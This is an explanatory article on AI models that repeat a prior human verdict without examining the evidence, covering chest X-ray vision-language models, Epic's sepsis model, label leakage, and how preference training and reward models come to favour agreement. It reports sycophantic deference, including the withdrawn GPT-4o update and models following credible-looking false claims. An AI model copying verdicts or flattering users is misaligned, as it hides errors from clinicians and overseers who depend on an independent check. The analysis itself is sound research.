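# AI systems that repeat an earlier human verdict instead of checking the evidence

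## What it means to copy an earlier verdict

People now ask AI systems to judge whether a scan shows a disease, what mark an essay deserves, or whether a change to a program is safe. Often someone has already judged the case, and that judgment is in the same file as the material the system is supposed to examine. The system may examine the material or just repeat the earlier judgment, and a reader cannot tell which from the answer alone.

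Suppose a patient had a chest X-ray this morning, and a radiologist wrote "no collapse" in the patient's report last week. A doctor gives the X-ray and the report to a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text together as input) and asks whether the lung has collapsed. The model answers that it has not.

The X-ray is the *evidence*, the material that the question is about. The radiologist's "no collapse" is the *prior verdict*, a judgment on the case that is already in the model's input. In other settings, the evidence might be an essay or a piece of code, and the prior verdict a grade, a label or a reviewer's comment. The *truth* is the state of the lung this morning. The *model's answer* can match the prior verdict without matching the truth. Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Modalens*, a study of medical vision-language models, point out that a report may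 describe an earlier examination, be wrong, or name a finding that has since resolved. The radiologist could have read last week's film correctly, and the lung could have collapsed since.

*Copying*, or echoing, means giving the earlier verdict as one's own answer regardless of the evidence. A model that agrees with the verdict because of the evidence is not copying. Suppose someone leaves the radiologist's report unchanged but replaces the X-ray with one that shows an unmistakable collapse. If the model still answers no, and would have answered yes had the radiologist written "collapse", then it is copying. It was also copying in the original case, even if its answer was correct.

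Agreement with the radiologist is a poor guide to whether a model copied the verdict, because a model that reads X-rays well will mostly agree with a radiologist who reads them well. Disagreement is not much better as a sign that the model used the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to a range of models and found one that answered yes regardless of the image. Such a model would contradict the radiologist in the example without using the film. Giving the model the film does not settle the question either, since *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) notes that providing two inputs does not ensure that a model uses both.

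Copying comes in degrees. A model's answers may depend on the evidence in easy cases and on the verdict in hard ones, or on both in all cases. Researchers therefore change one input at a time and count how many answers change with it. They also need a baseline, because two competent readers of the same case will share some conclusions anyway. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) first record what a model produces from the case alone. They then attribute to the clinician's influence only the additional overlap that appears once the model has seen the clinician's reasoning.

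### Why following a verdict can be rational

Relying on an earlier verdict can be reasonable, because the verdict may itself be evidence. An experienced radiologist's reading of a film, for example, is information about the lung. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, a framework for measuring how models change their estimates, start from the premise that a rational agent should treat another person's opinion as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, add that a change of mind is fairly judged by the support available at the time. Whether the new answer is correct is a separate question, since credible evidence can point the wrong way and a baseless assertion can happen to be true.

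According to *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology*, radiologists need to compare new findings with earlier ones when a patient returns for follow-up, and failing to consult old reports can itself lead to misdiagnosis.

A small calculation shows how far the case for deference goes. Suppose that a doctor is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that the model's own reading of the film, with no verdict in view, is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to slip on the films where the doctor slips, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Out of 100 cases, the expected numbers are these:

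| | Model's own reading right | Model's own reading wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 63 | 27 |
| Doctor wrong | 7 | 3 |

The doctor and the model agree in 66 cases, and both are right in 63 of those. They disagree in the other 34, and the doctor is right in 27 of these, or about 79%. To be right as often as possible, the model should therefore always give the doctor's answer, even when its own reading differs. It will then be right 90% of the time instead of 70%. This is copying by the definition above, since nothing in the film can change the answer, but it involves no error of reasoning.

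But the doctor may have asked for a second opinion to find out whether she had made a mistake. She has made one in ten of the 100 cases, and in all ten the model repeats her verdict. If the model had reported its own reading, it would have contradicted her in seven of those ten cases, but it would also have raised 27 false alarms. Copying her verdict makes the model's opinion right 90% of the time instead of 70%, but it also means that the opinion can never reveal her mistakes.

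The case for deferring assumes that the doctor is 90% accurate on the question now being asked. A week-old report describes a lung that may have changed, so it is less accurate about this morning than about last week. If its accuracy about this morning falls below 70%, deferring is the worse policy even when the only goal is accuracy.

The other assumption is that every film is equally hard for the model, which makes always deferring to the doctor the best policy. Suppose instead that the model is 95% reliable on a fifth of the films and about 64% reliable on the rest, so that its average is still 70%, while the doctor is 90% reliable on all of them. The model should then overrule her on the clear films, which raises overall accuracy from 90% to 91%. Per hundred cases, it catches about two of her ten mistakes and wrongly overrules her about once. Real cases seem likely to look more like this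 than like the simple version, so a model that never departs from the verdict is probably also less accurate than it could be. Still, even a model that weighed the film and the verdict ideally would miss roughly eight of the ten mistakes.

### Accuracy and independence

One might want two things from a second opinion: accuracy, which is the share of cases it gets right, and independence, which here means that it does not simply go wrong wherever the first opinion does. Seeing a competent person's earlier verdict tends to make the second opinion more accurate but less independent.

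The philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses this problem in *Experts* (2001), where he asks how much weight a layperson should give to agreement among several experts. He considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, and the argument also applies to the X-ray. Before anyone looks, the odds that the lung is intact are even. The doctor then reports "no collapse". She would do so 90% of the time if the lung were intact and 10% of the time if it had collapsed, so the odds become 9 to 1. If a second reader agrees with her, the odds are multiplied by the probability that this reader would agree if she is right, divided by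 the probability that this reader would agree if she is wrong. For an independent reader who is right 70% of the time, this ratio is 0.7/0.3, and the odds rise to 21 to 1. A reader who always follows her would agree whether she is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1/1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

Even an imperfect follower's agreement can add nothing, because its value depends on the ratio between how often the follower agrees when the doctor is right and how often when she is wrong. If a reader agrees with her 80% of the time in both cases, or 40% in both, the agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A model that copies most verdicts and departs from the rest at random fits the description, though a user might well mistake its occasional disagreement for a sign of judgment.

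A second reader can see the first verdict and still form an opinion that carries weight of its own. Goldman describes two ways to reach such an opinion. One is to bypass the first person altogether, like another eyewitness. The other is to hear the first person's reasons, look for objections that person never considered, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. Someone who does this takes the earlier verdict into account but can still reject it when it is false. Whether models reliably do the same when they can see a verdict is an empirical question, and much of the research on copying bears on it.

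There is some evidence that people who get AI help become more accurate overall but less independent of the AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 human raters on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. In one condition, an AI model split each task into parts and filled in those it was confident about, and the rater edited these and filled in the rest. Three-person committees were 64.5% accurate with this help and 62.5% accurate without it. But on the questions that the same model got wrong when working alone, they were 21.8% accurate with help and 36.2% without. The comparison was observational, so the difference may not all be due to the assistance. Someone judging by the overall score alone would still think the assisted raters were the better overseers, even though they were much worse on the questions where the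 AI most needed correcting.

Lopez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about models that see human reasoning. In their simulations, expert input improved the models' diagnoses and misleading input worsened them. They conclude that current models amplify both good and bad human reasoning and do not reliably serve as an independent safety net.

### Neighbouring terms

Several established terms overlap with copying, and it is easy to run them together.

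*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with what its user believes or wants to hear. A model can copy a verdict even when no user has a stake in the answer, since the verdict may come from a stranger's report or a database field. The two probably share causes, since Shapira and colleagues found that four leading models followed a false claim when it did not come from the user. They attached the same claim to various sources, and the models followed it far more often when the source looked credible.

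*Anchoring* is the pull of a judgment toward a value seen beforehand. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%. An anchored judgment may still respond to the evidence, but too little. Copying is the extreme case, in which the judgment doesn't respond to the evidence at all.

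*Label leakage* is the presence in a model's input of information that gives away the answer on which the model is scored. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that predict death in hospital from billing codes, including "brain death", that staff finalize only after the patient has left. Such leakage can raise the score of a model that copies, but it is a defect in the input, and copying is something the model does with that input.

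*Automation bias* runs in the opposite direction, with people accepting an automated recommendation and disregarding what contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

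People also copy one another. Radiologists use the term *alliterative bias* for repeating an error from an earlier report when reading a new film. *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* (Haddad, Salame and Tack, 2023) describes a 79-year-old man with a persistent cough and repeated pneumonia who had a metal dental crown in the main airway to his right lung. The crown was plainly visible as a round, dense object on three successive X-rays, taken over two months, before a clinician pointed it out. Haddad and her co-authors attribute the first miss to an error of judgment and the later ones, more probably, to the influence of the earlier reports.

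### AI judges and scalable oversight

The clearest examples come from radiology, but the same thing occurs wherever one system checks work that someone has already assessed. An *AI judge* is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human grader. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a judge that scores notes drafted by an AI scribe, software that writes up medical consultations, for accuracy, completeness and tone. The score may send a note to a clinician or trigger a revision, and developers may use many such scores to train the scribe. Kapetanovic and colleagues observe that an earlier score can easily stay in a judge's input, for instance as a tag on a revised draft, but that developers tend to assume each new judgment is independent of the last. They also note that earlier scores can help calibrate human raters when individual ratings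 are noisy.

This matters most in *scalable oversight*, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Most proposals use other AI systems to help. One model criticizes another's work, or two models debate before a human judge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) notes that all such schemes depend on the check remaining informative when the model being checked is wrong. The paper measures this as the share of the more accurate party's errors that the other party exposes by disagreeing. The share is zero when the other party makes all the same errors. The same condition applies when an AI checks a human's verdict. In the X-ray example, the model's own reading exposes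 70% of the doctor's errors, while the deferring model, though accurate, exposes none.

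## Why training can reward copying

To train a model, a developer shows it many cases, each with a *label*, the answer that counts as correct. The developer then adjusts the model so that its answers match the labels more closely. Whether training rewards copying depends largely on where the labels come from.

### When the verdict is also the label

Suppose again that a doctor is right about 90 out of 100 X-rays. The model receives both the film and her verdict, and the developer uses the same verdict as the label. A model that copies her verdicts scores 100, while a model that is always right scores 90, because it is marked wrong on the ten films she misread. Further training on these labels pushes the second model towards copying her.

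Few developers would reward copying on purpose, but training can do so indirectly. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) describes NIH-CXR14, a widely used collection of 112,120 chest X-rays whose disease labels come from software that searched the radiologists' reports. If a model is trained on such labels with the report in its input, it only needs to find the right sentence in the report to produce the correct label.

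If the input doesn't include the doctor's verdict, the model can't copy it, but the labels still reward the model for predicting what she would say. Suppose she tends to miss small lung collapses behind the collarbone. A model that learns to miss them too will score higher than one that finds them. AI oversight researchers call such a model a "human simulator".

Now suppose a second doctor supplies the labels. On the 90 films where the first doctor is right, a copier and a perfect reader give the same answer, so their scores can differ only on her ten mistakes. If the second doctor's labels repeat six of those mistakes, the copier gains six points and the perfect reader four. On a yes-or-no question, copying scores higher than perfect reading whenever the labels repeat more than half of the first doctor's mistakes.

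Inaccurate labels do much less harm when their errors are independent of the earlier verdict. If the second doctor also errs on one film in ten, but independently of the first, the perfect reader matches 90 labels out of 100 and the copier only 82. A developer worried about copying should therefore ask whether the labelers saw the earlier verdict before labeling, as well as how often they were wrong.

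### When independent experts supply the labels

Suppose next that the labels are always correct, because they come from a panel of experts who never saw the doctor's verdict. Copying her now scores 90. If the model ignores her and reads the film itself, its score depends on its own accuracy, which at the start of training may be no better than a coin toss. Copying therefore scores higher until the model reads films more accurately than she does.

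As in the earlier calculation, the best policy is for the model to follow her except on films it can read more reliably than she does.

Training can find this policy in principle, but showing the model the doctor's verdict removes much of the reward for learning to read films. A model that can't see the verdict gains 20 percentage points when it improves from guessing to reading films with 70% accuracy. If it can see the verdict and every film is equally hard, the same improvement gains nothing, because repeating the verdict is still the most accurate policy.

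Developers usually train on a finer measure than the share of correct answers. The model gives a probability for each possible answer, and its penalty, the *loss*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the labelled answer. A confident mistake therefore gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. On this measure, a reading of the film that is right 70% of the time still helps a model that has the verdict, since the model can be more confident when the two agree and less confident when they conflict. The table gives the lowest average loss a model can reach in each situation, assuming the doctor's errors are independent of the model's.

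| Input and labels | Model cannot read films | Model reads films with 70% accuracy | Reward for learning to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film only, correct labels | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| Film and verdict, correct labels | 0.325 | 0.295 | 0.030 |
| Film and verdict, the verdict as label | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So showing the verdict during training removes nearly two thirds of the reward for this much skill at reading the evidence, even when the labels are perfect, and all of that reward when the verdict is the label.

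Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that developers commonly train models that predict patients' outcomes to minimize average loss, and that this goal does not distinguish signs of a patient's condition from signs of what clinicians already think about it. They also cite theory and experiments in which neural networks, under certain conditions, favoured simple features and sometimes ignored complex ones that predicted better. The words "no collapse" are a much simpler feature than a faint line at the edge of a lung. A model might therefore learn to rely on the words early in training and then gain little from using the film, though experiments are needed to show how often this happens in practice.

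### Verdicts that nobody wrote down

A model can still pick up a clinician's verdict after the report is deleted from its input, because clinicians' actions also reveal what they think. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The order enters the patient's record before anyone knows the result, and a model can learn that patients with such an order are more likely to be having a heart attack.

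*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *clinician-initiated data* for records that exist because a clinician made a decision, such as non-routine test orders, prescriptions, referrals and diagnoses. Routine tests and measurements of the body form a separate category. A blood test can supply both kinds of data, since ordering it in the middle of the night reflects someone's concern, while the result describes the patient. In a study the paper cites, the time of a white blood cell test was surprisingly informative. Patients with abnormal counts were, on average, more likely to be alive three years later than patients with normal counts from tests at unusual hours.

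Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well models could perform with such data by training neural networks on billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The records listed what staff did and used on the first day, but contained no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The team compared the networks with published models that used the full medical record.

They measured how well a model ranks patients by risk using the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died in hospital than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

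| Outcome | Billing records only | Full medical record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison is rough. The published models came from two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, whereas the billing models sometimes had as little as half an hour because the patient arrived late in the evening. The billing models also had demographic and provider details, which alone accounted for most of the performance. And the result shows that a model could do nearly as well from clinicians' actions as from the whole record, not that the models with the whole record relied on those actions.

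A model that relies on doctors' decisions can mislead them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues imagine a doctor who orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition. The result is normal and she drops the idea, but the model still reports a high risk because she placed the order. She may mistake this for an independent warning and start looking for its cause, even though the high risk score reflects only her earlier suspicion.

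Standard checks for label leakage do not catch a model's reliance on the doctor's order. Yang and colleagues point out that these checks test whether information was available at the moment of prediction, and the order was. But the order exists only because someone already suspects the disease, so a good score obtained with it is little evidence of how well the model works for patients whom nobody suspects of having the disease.

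### The Epic sepsis model

The clearest test of this problem concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill. Early treatment is very important. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical record software, offers hospitals a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. A company spokesperson told TechTarget that the model was meant to identify patients early whom clinicians might otherwise miss.

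Both the labels and the inputs of the first version of Epic's sepsis model partly reflected clinicians' verdicts. Karandeep Singh, who evaluated the model at the University of Michigan, told Malcom (*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*) that Epic had counted sepsis as beginning when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh said the developers had, in effect, trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, although clinicians miss some cases. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs.

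Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the scores that this version had produced during 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took the highest score each patient had received up to a certain moment, and then moved that moment earlier. In the last row of the table, they counted only scores from before any sign that clinicians had begun to act, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. (A blood culture looks for bacteria, and a high lactate level can indicate that tissues lack oxygen.)

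| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Patients who have met the criteria are visibly ill, and the model may be responding to that, so the drop from 0.87 to 0.62 is not evidence of copying. The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is more suggestive of copying. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, and without the scores from after those orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. When Kamran and colleagues used one type of order at a time as the cut-off, blood cultures made the most difference, with an AUROC of 0.53, and fluids the least, with 0.61. This fits the idea that the model had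 picked up on clinicians' suspicion, since doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis.

Another possible explanation is that an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less information of every kind. Among patients who developed sepsis, the median number of laboratory and medication orders on record was 79 when they met the criteria and 22 at the first sign of treatment. To check this explanation, Kamran and colleagues first divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the amount of data available. The model did worse before treatment in every group, though the gap narrowed as the data increased. They then built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

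The simple model's drop of 0.09 is more than half of the Epic model's 0.15, so much of the Epic model's decline may have come from having earlier and scarcer data. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much it depended on the orders. That estimate is uncertain, partly because the simple model's nursing scores may also reflect someone's concern. Yang and colleagues also warn that moving the cut-off changes which patients the test compares, so the drop cannot directly measure the contribution of clinical judgment. Kamran and colleagues concluded that the data and the orders probably both contributed. Their study is strong evidence that this version was of no use at that hospital before clinicians acted, but weaker evidence about why.

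Epic's spokesperson replied to Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations using the same model with different workflows had reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. This is compatible with the Michigan result, because an alert could save lives by getting a busy team to act on a suspicion it already has. But the mortality figure is doubtful. The study behind it compared patients before and after the alerts began and identified sepsis from billing codes, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. If staff became more alert to sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if the model saved nobody.

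### Later versions of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. The company also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review).

On the evidence so far, the new version depends much less on clinicians having already acted. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90, when the study counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For patients the model correctly flagged, the warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the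 health system.

Dutta and colleagues applied the Michigan test to 198,494 encounters in another health system, where clinicians could not see the scores. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cut-off was the first lactate order, but did not fall when it was the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. In their discussion, Dutta and colleagues report no significant degradation and do not mention this drop. A second measure, which reflects how many flagged patients really have sepsis, rose at the lactate cut-off. But that measure also rises when sepsis is more common among the patients counted, and the cut-off may have changed which patients were counted. The lactate result leaves open the possibility that the new version still relies partly on clinicians' suspicion.

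The labels are another problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, as is usual when researchers apply Sepsis-3 to electronic records. A patient with sepsis whom nobody suspected therefore counts as healthy, and a model that flags her is scored as wrong. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out cases that never received treatment. Epic also trained the second version on Sepsis-3, so that version may have learned from the same kind of label. The high scores show that the model can anticipate what clinicians will later recognize, which is valuable, but not whether it can find sepsis that clinicians would have missed.

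The scores also depend on whether they are calculated per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospitalizations with a version that had not been adjusted to local patients. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours. Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap, with figures of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions over four hours. But they used only the per-patient method, which gives higher scores, to compare the model with clinicians' own recognition of sepsis.

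In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second, according to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues.

### Chest drains and surgical ink

A doctor's verdict can also be visible in an image. In *pneumothorax*, air leaks into the chest and collapses a lung, and doctors often insert a tube to let the air out. A chest X-ray taken afterwards shows the tube. A model trained on such X-rays can score well by finding the tube, which is usually there because someone has already made the diagnosis.

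*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2019) examined how an overall score can hide poor performance on medically important groups of patients. Pedersen and colleagues report that the study found a neural network trained to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung) had an AUROC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. Help would matter most on the films without drains, since a patient whose collapsed lung everyone has missed will not have a drain for it.

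Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large collections of chest X-rays when the researchers excluded images with drains. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues tested six models trained to match images to text, and all six did worse on X-rays without drains.

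The gap varies a good deal. Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of one of these models, MedCLIP, and the best comparison they could make gave an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But their drain labels were unreliable. For films without pneumothorax, the labels came from another model, and when the researchers checked five of the images themselves, three labelled as having no drain did have one. Films with and without drains may also differ in other ways, such as how severe the collapse is, so a gap between the two groups does not by itself prove that a model relies on the drain.

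Models don't have to depend on chest tubes to detect a pneumothorax. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built a system that first locates the lungs and then examines the small patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. It performed about equally well on X-rays with and without chest tubes, and it found cases that had gone unnoticed in a large collection of X-ray studies.

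A similar problem occurs in skin cancer diagnosis. Doctors sometimes mark the skin beside a suspicious mole with surgical ink, which then appears in photographs of the mole. Unlike a drain, which usually follows a diagnosis, the ink may record only a suspicion. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested the ink's effect on a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019), the ink raised the network's estimates of the probability of melanoma, which led to more false alarms on harmless moles.

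### How preference training rewards agreement

Language models such as those behind chatbots go through a further training stage that uses human opinion directly. Developers show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices, and adjust the chatbot so that its replies get a higher predicted reward.

Suppose a doctor writes "I see no collapse, do you agree?" and later rates two replies, one that agrees and one that points to a collapse. If she can't check the film again, she may prefer the reply that matches her own reading. Her rating then repeats her verdict, so a model gets the most reward by copying her, just as it did when the verdict was the label.

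Careful raters only partly solve the problem. Even if a panel knew the truth about every film and always preferred the correct reply, it would prefer the reply that agrees with the doctor in 90 out of 100 comparisons, because she is right 90% of the time. A reward model that cannot read films will learn from these choices to reward agreement, including on the ten films where she is wrong. To reward corrections, the reward model must itself be able to tell from the evidence when the doctor has made a mistake.

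Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In a common form of the method, the developer looks for the policy that maximizes average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a number β setting the strength of the penalty. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time when the two replies are otherwise equally good. The standard reward model turns these 3-to-2 odds into a reward difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The best policy then multiplies the original model's odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). If the original model agreed half the time, the trained model would agree 88% of the time with β at 0.2 and 98% of the time with β at 0.1.

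People seem to like agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, who rated sycophantic replies as better in quality and placed more trust in the model that gave them. The experiments concerned personal conflicts, so they do not show that a radiologist would want agreement from a second opinion on a film.

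In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too agreeable. The company later wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Preference training probably cannot explain all copying. The sepsis model and the X-ray classifiers had no preference training, and the language models that Shapira and colleagues tested also deferred to credible-looking sources other than the user. Ordinary training on correct answers could also produce that behaviour, since credible sources are usually right.

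## Doctors' findings shown beside a scan or a case

In medicine, the credible source is often a report filed with the scan. The *evidence effect* is how much a model's answers change when researchers change only the evidence, such as the X-ray, and the *verdict effect* is how much they change when researchers change only the prior verdict. A model that copies the prior verdict has a large verdict effect and an evidence effect close to zero.

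### Swapping the X-ray

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues measured the evidence effect with and without a radiologist's report in the input. They mainly tested MedGemma-27B, a medical vision-language model from Google. They took 3,199 chest X-rays of 293 patients from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and their reports, and asked the model 14 yes-or-no questions about each. Thirteen questions were about particular findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture, and one was about whether the X-ray showed any acute problem. They then replaced each X-ray with another, nearly always from the same patient, and asked the same questions again. In the runs with a report, they kept the report on the first X-ray.

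Without a report, the model changed its answer in 20.94% of the 44,786 trials, compared with 4.26% with the report. The report therefore reduced the model's response to the image by about four fifths.

Even a perfect reader would often give the same answer twice, because two X-rays of one patient tend to show many of the same things. According to the collection's labels, the right answer differed between the two X-rays in 21% of trials. Without a report, the model changed its answer about as often as it should have, but often in the wrong trials. In a first run, with a prompt that did not ask for a yes or no, it changed its answer in 15% of trials where the right answer had changed and 18% where it had not. Some of the sensitivity that the report removed was therefore of little use.

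The labels are a weak point of the study. Software extracted them from the radiologists' reports, so they record what a radiologist wrote about each X-ray, which may not be what the X-ray shows. This does not affect the figures of 4.26% and 20.94%, which only count changed answers, but it does affect any claim about accuracy. In Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues' first run, the model scored 77% with the report alone and 72% with the report and the X-ray, on a scale where a constant answer gets 50%. The image may have misled the model, but the model would also lose points for noticing something the radiologist had missed.

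The report's effect also varied widely between findings. Without a report, the model answered yes to nearly every question about five of the 14 findings in the first run, so a new X-ray could hardly change its answers. For two of these five, the model changed its answer more often with the report. It did so in 7% of trials with the report and 5% without for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and in 11% and 1% for tubes and other devices. The overall effect comes from the other findings. On pneumonia, for example, the model changed its answer in 2.5% of trials with the report and 33% without.

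The same pattern appeared in a smaller version of MedGemma and in Qwen and LLaVA models, though the questions and prompts varied somewhat. For example, the Qwen and LLaVA models answered questions about only six findings, which the researchers chose because they were neither very rare nor very common.

| Model | Answer changed, with report | Answer changed, without report |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 4.3% | 20.9% |
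| MedGemma-4B | 7.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.4% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 4.3% | 25.2% |

None of the last three models read X-rays well. Without a report, they scored between 54% and 66% on the original images, on the scale where a constant answer gets 50%. So there is good evidence that a report makes various models less responsive to the image, but much less evidence that these models would read the image correctly without one.

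### Reversing the report

A low evidence effect does not prove that the answers come from the report, since a model's answers may stay the same for other reasons. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues therefore edited the reports as well. In this test, they asked MedGemma-27B one question per X-ray, usually about a finding that the report described as present. When they replaced the sentences about that finding with sentences stating the opposite, the model's agreement with the original label fell from 93% to 4%. At least 89% of the answers must therefore have changed, although the X-rays were the same.

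Swapping the X-ray in the same set of cases changed the labeled correct answer 73% of the time. The model changed its answer 1.4% of the time, which is almost pure copying by the definition used here.

Most of the effect seems to depend on what the report says about the specific finding. When the researchers deleted only the sentences about that finding, the model became as sensitive to the image as it was with no report. Blocking the model's internal access to the report restored part of that sensitivity. Ordinary prose of the same length as the report had only a slight effect.

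In 1,038 of these cases, the X-ray was more recent than the report and had a different label, as in the earlier example of last week's report and this morning's X-ray. The model's answer still matched the old report in 90% of them. However, the researchers had not given the model the dates, so only the image could indicate that the report was out of date.

### Conflicts between text and image

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, ran a similar experiment that included two leading commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They drew 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR, half of them normal and half with exactly one of five abnormalities, and asked each model whether the X-ray was abnormal. They then made the X-ray and its accompanying text conflict by replacing the text in some runs, and the X-ray in others, with that of a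 patient with the opposite label.

| Model | Matching text and image | Conflicting text | Conflicting image | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen2-VL | 81% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 20% | 78% | 78% | 50% |

In the column for conflicting images, Restrepo and colleagues scored answers against the label of the original patient, whose text the model still had. GPT-5's 82% there therefore means that about 82% of its answers were wrong for the X-ray it was shown. Its answers matched the text 82% or 83% of the time, whether the X-ray agreed with the text, contradicted it or was missing.

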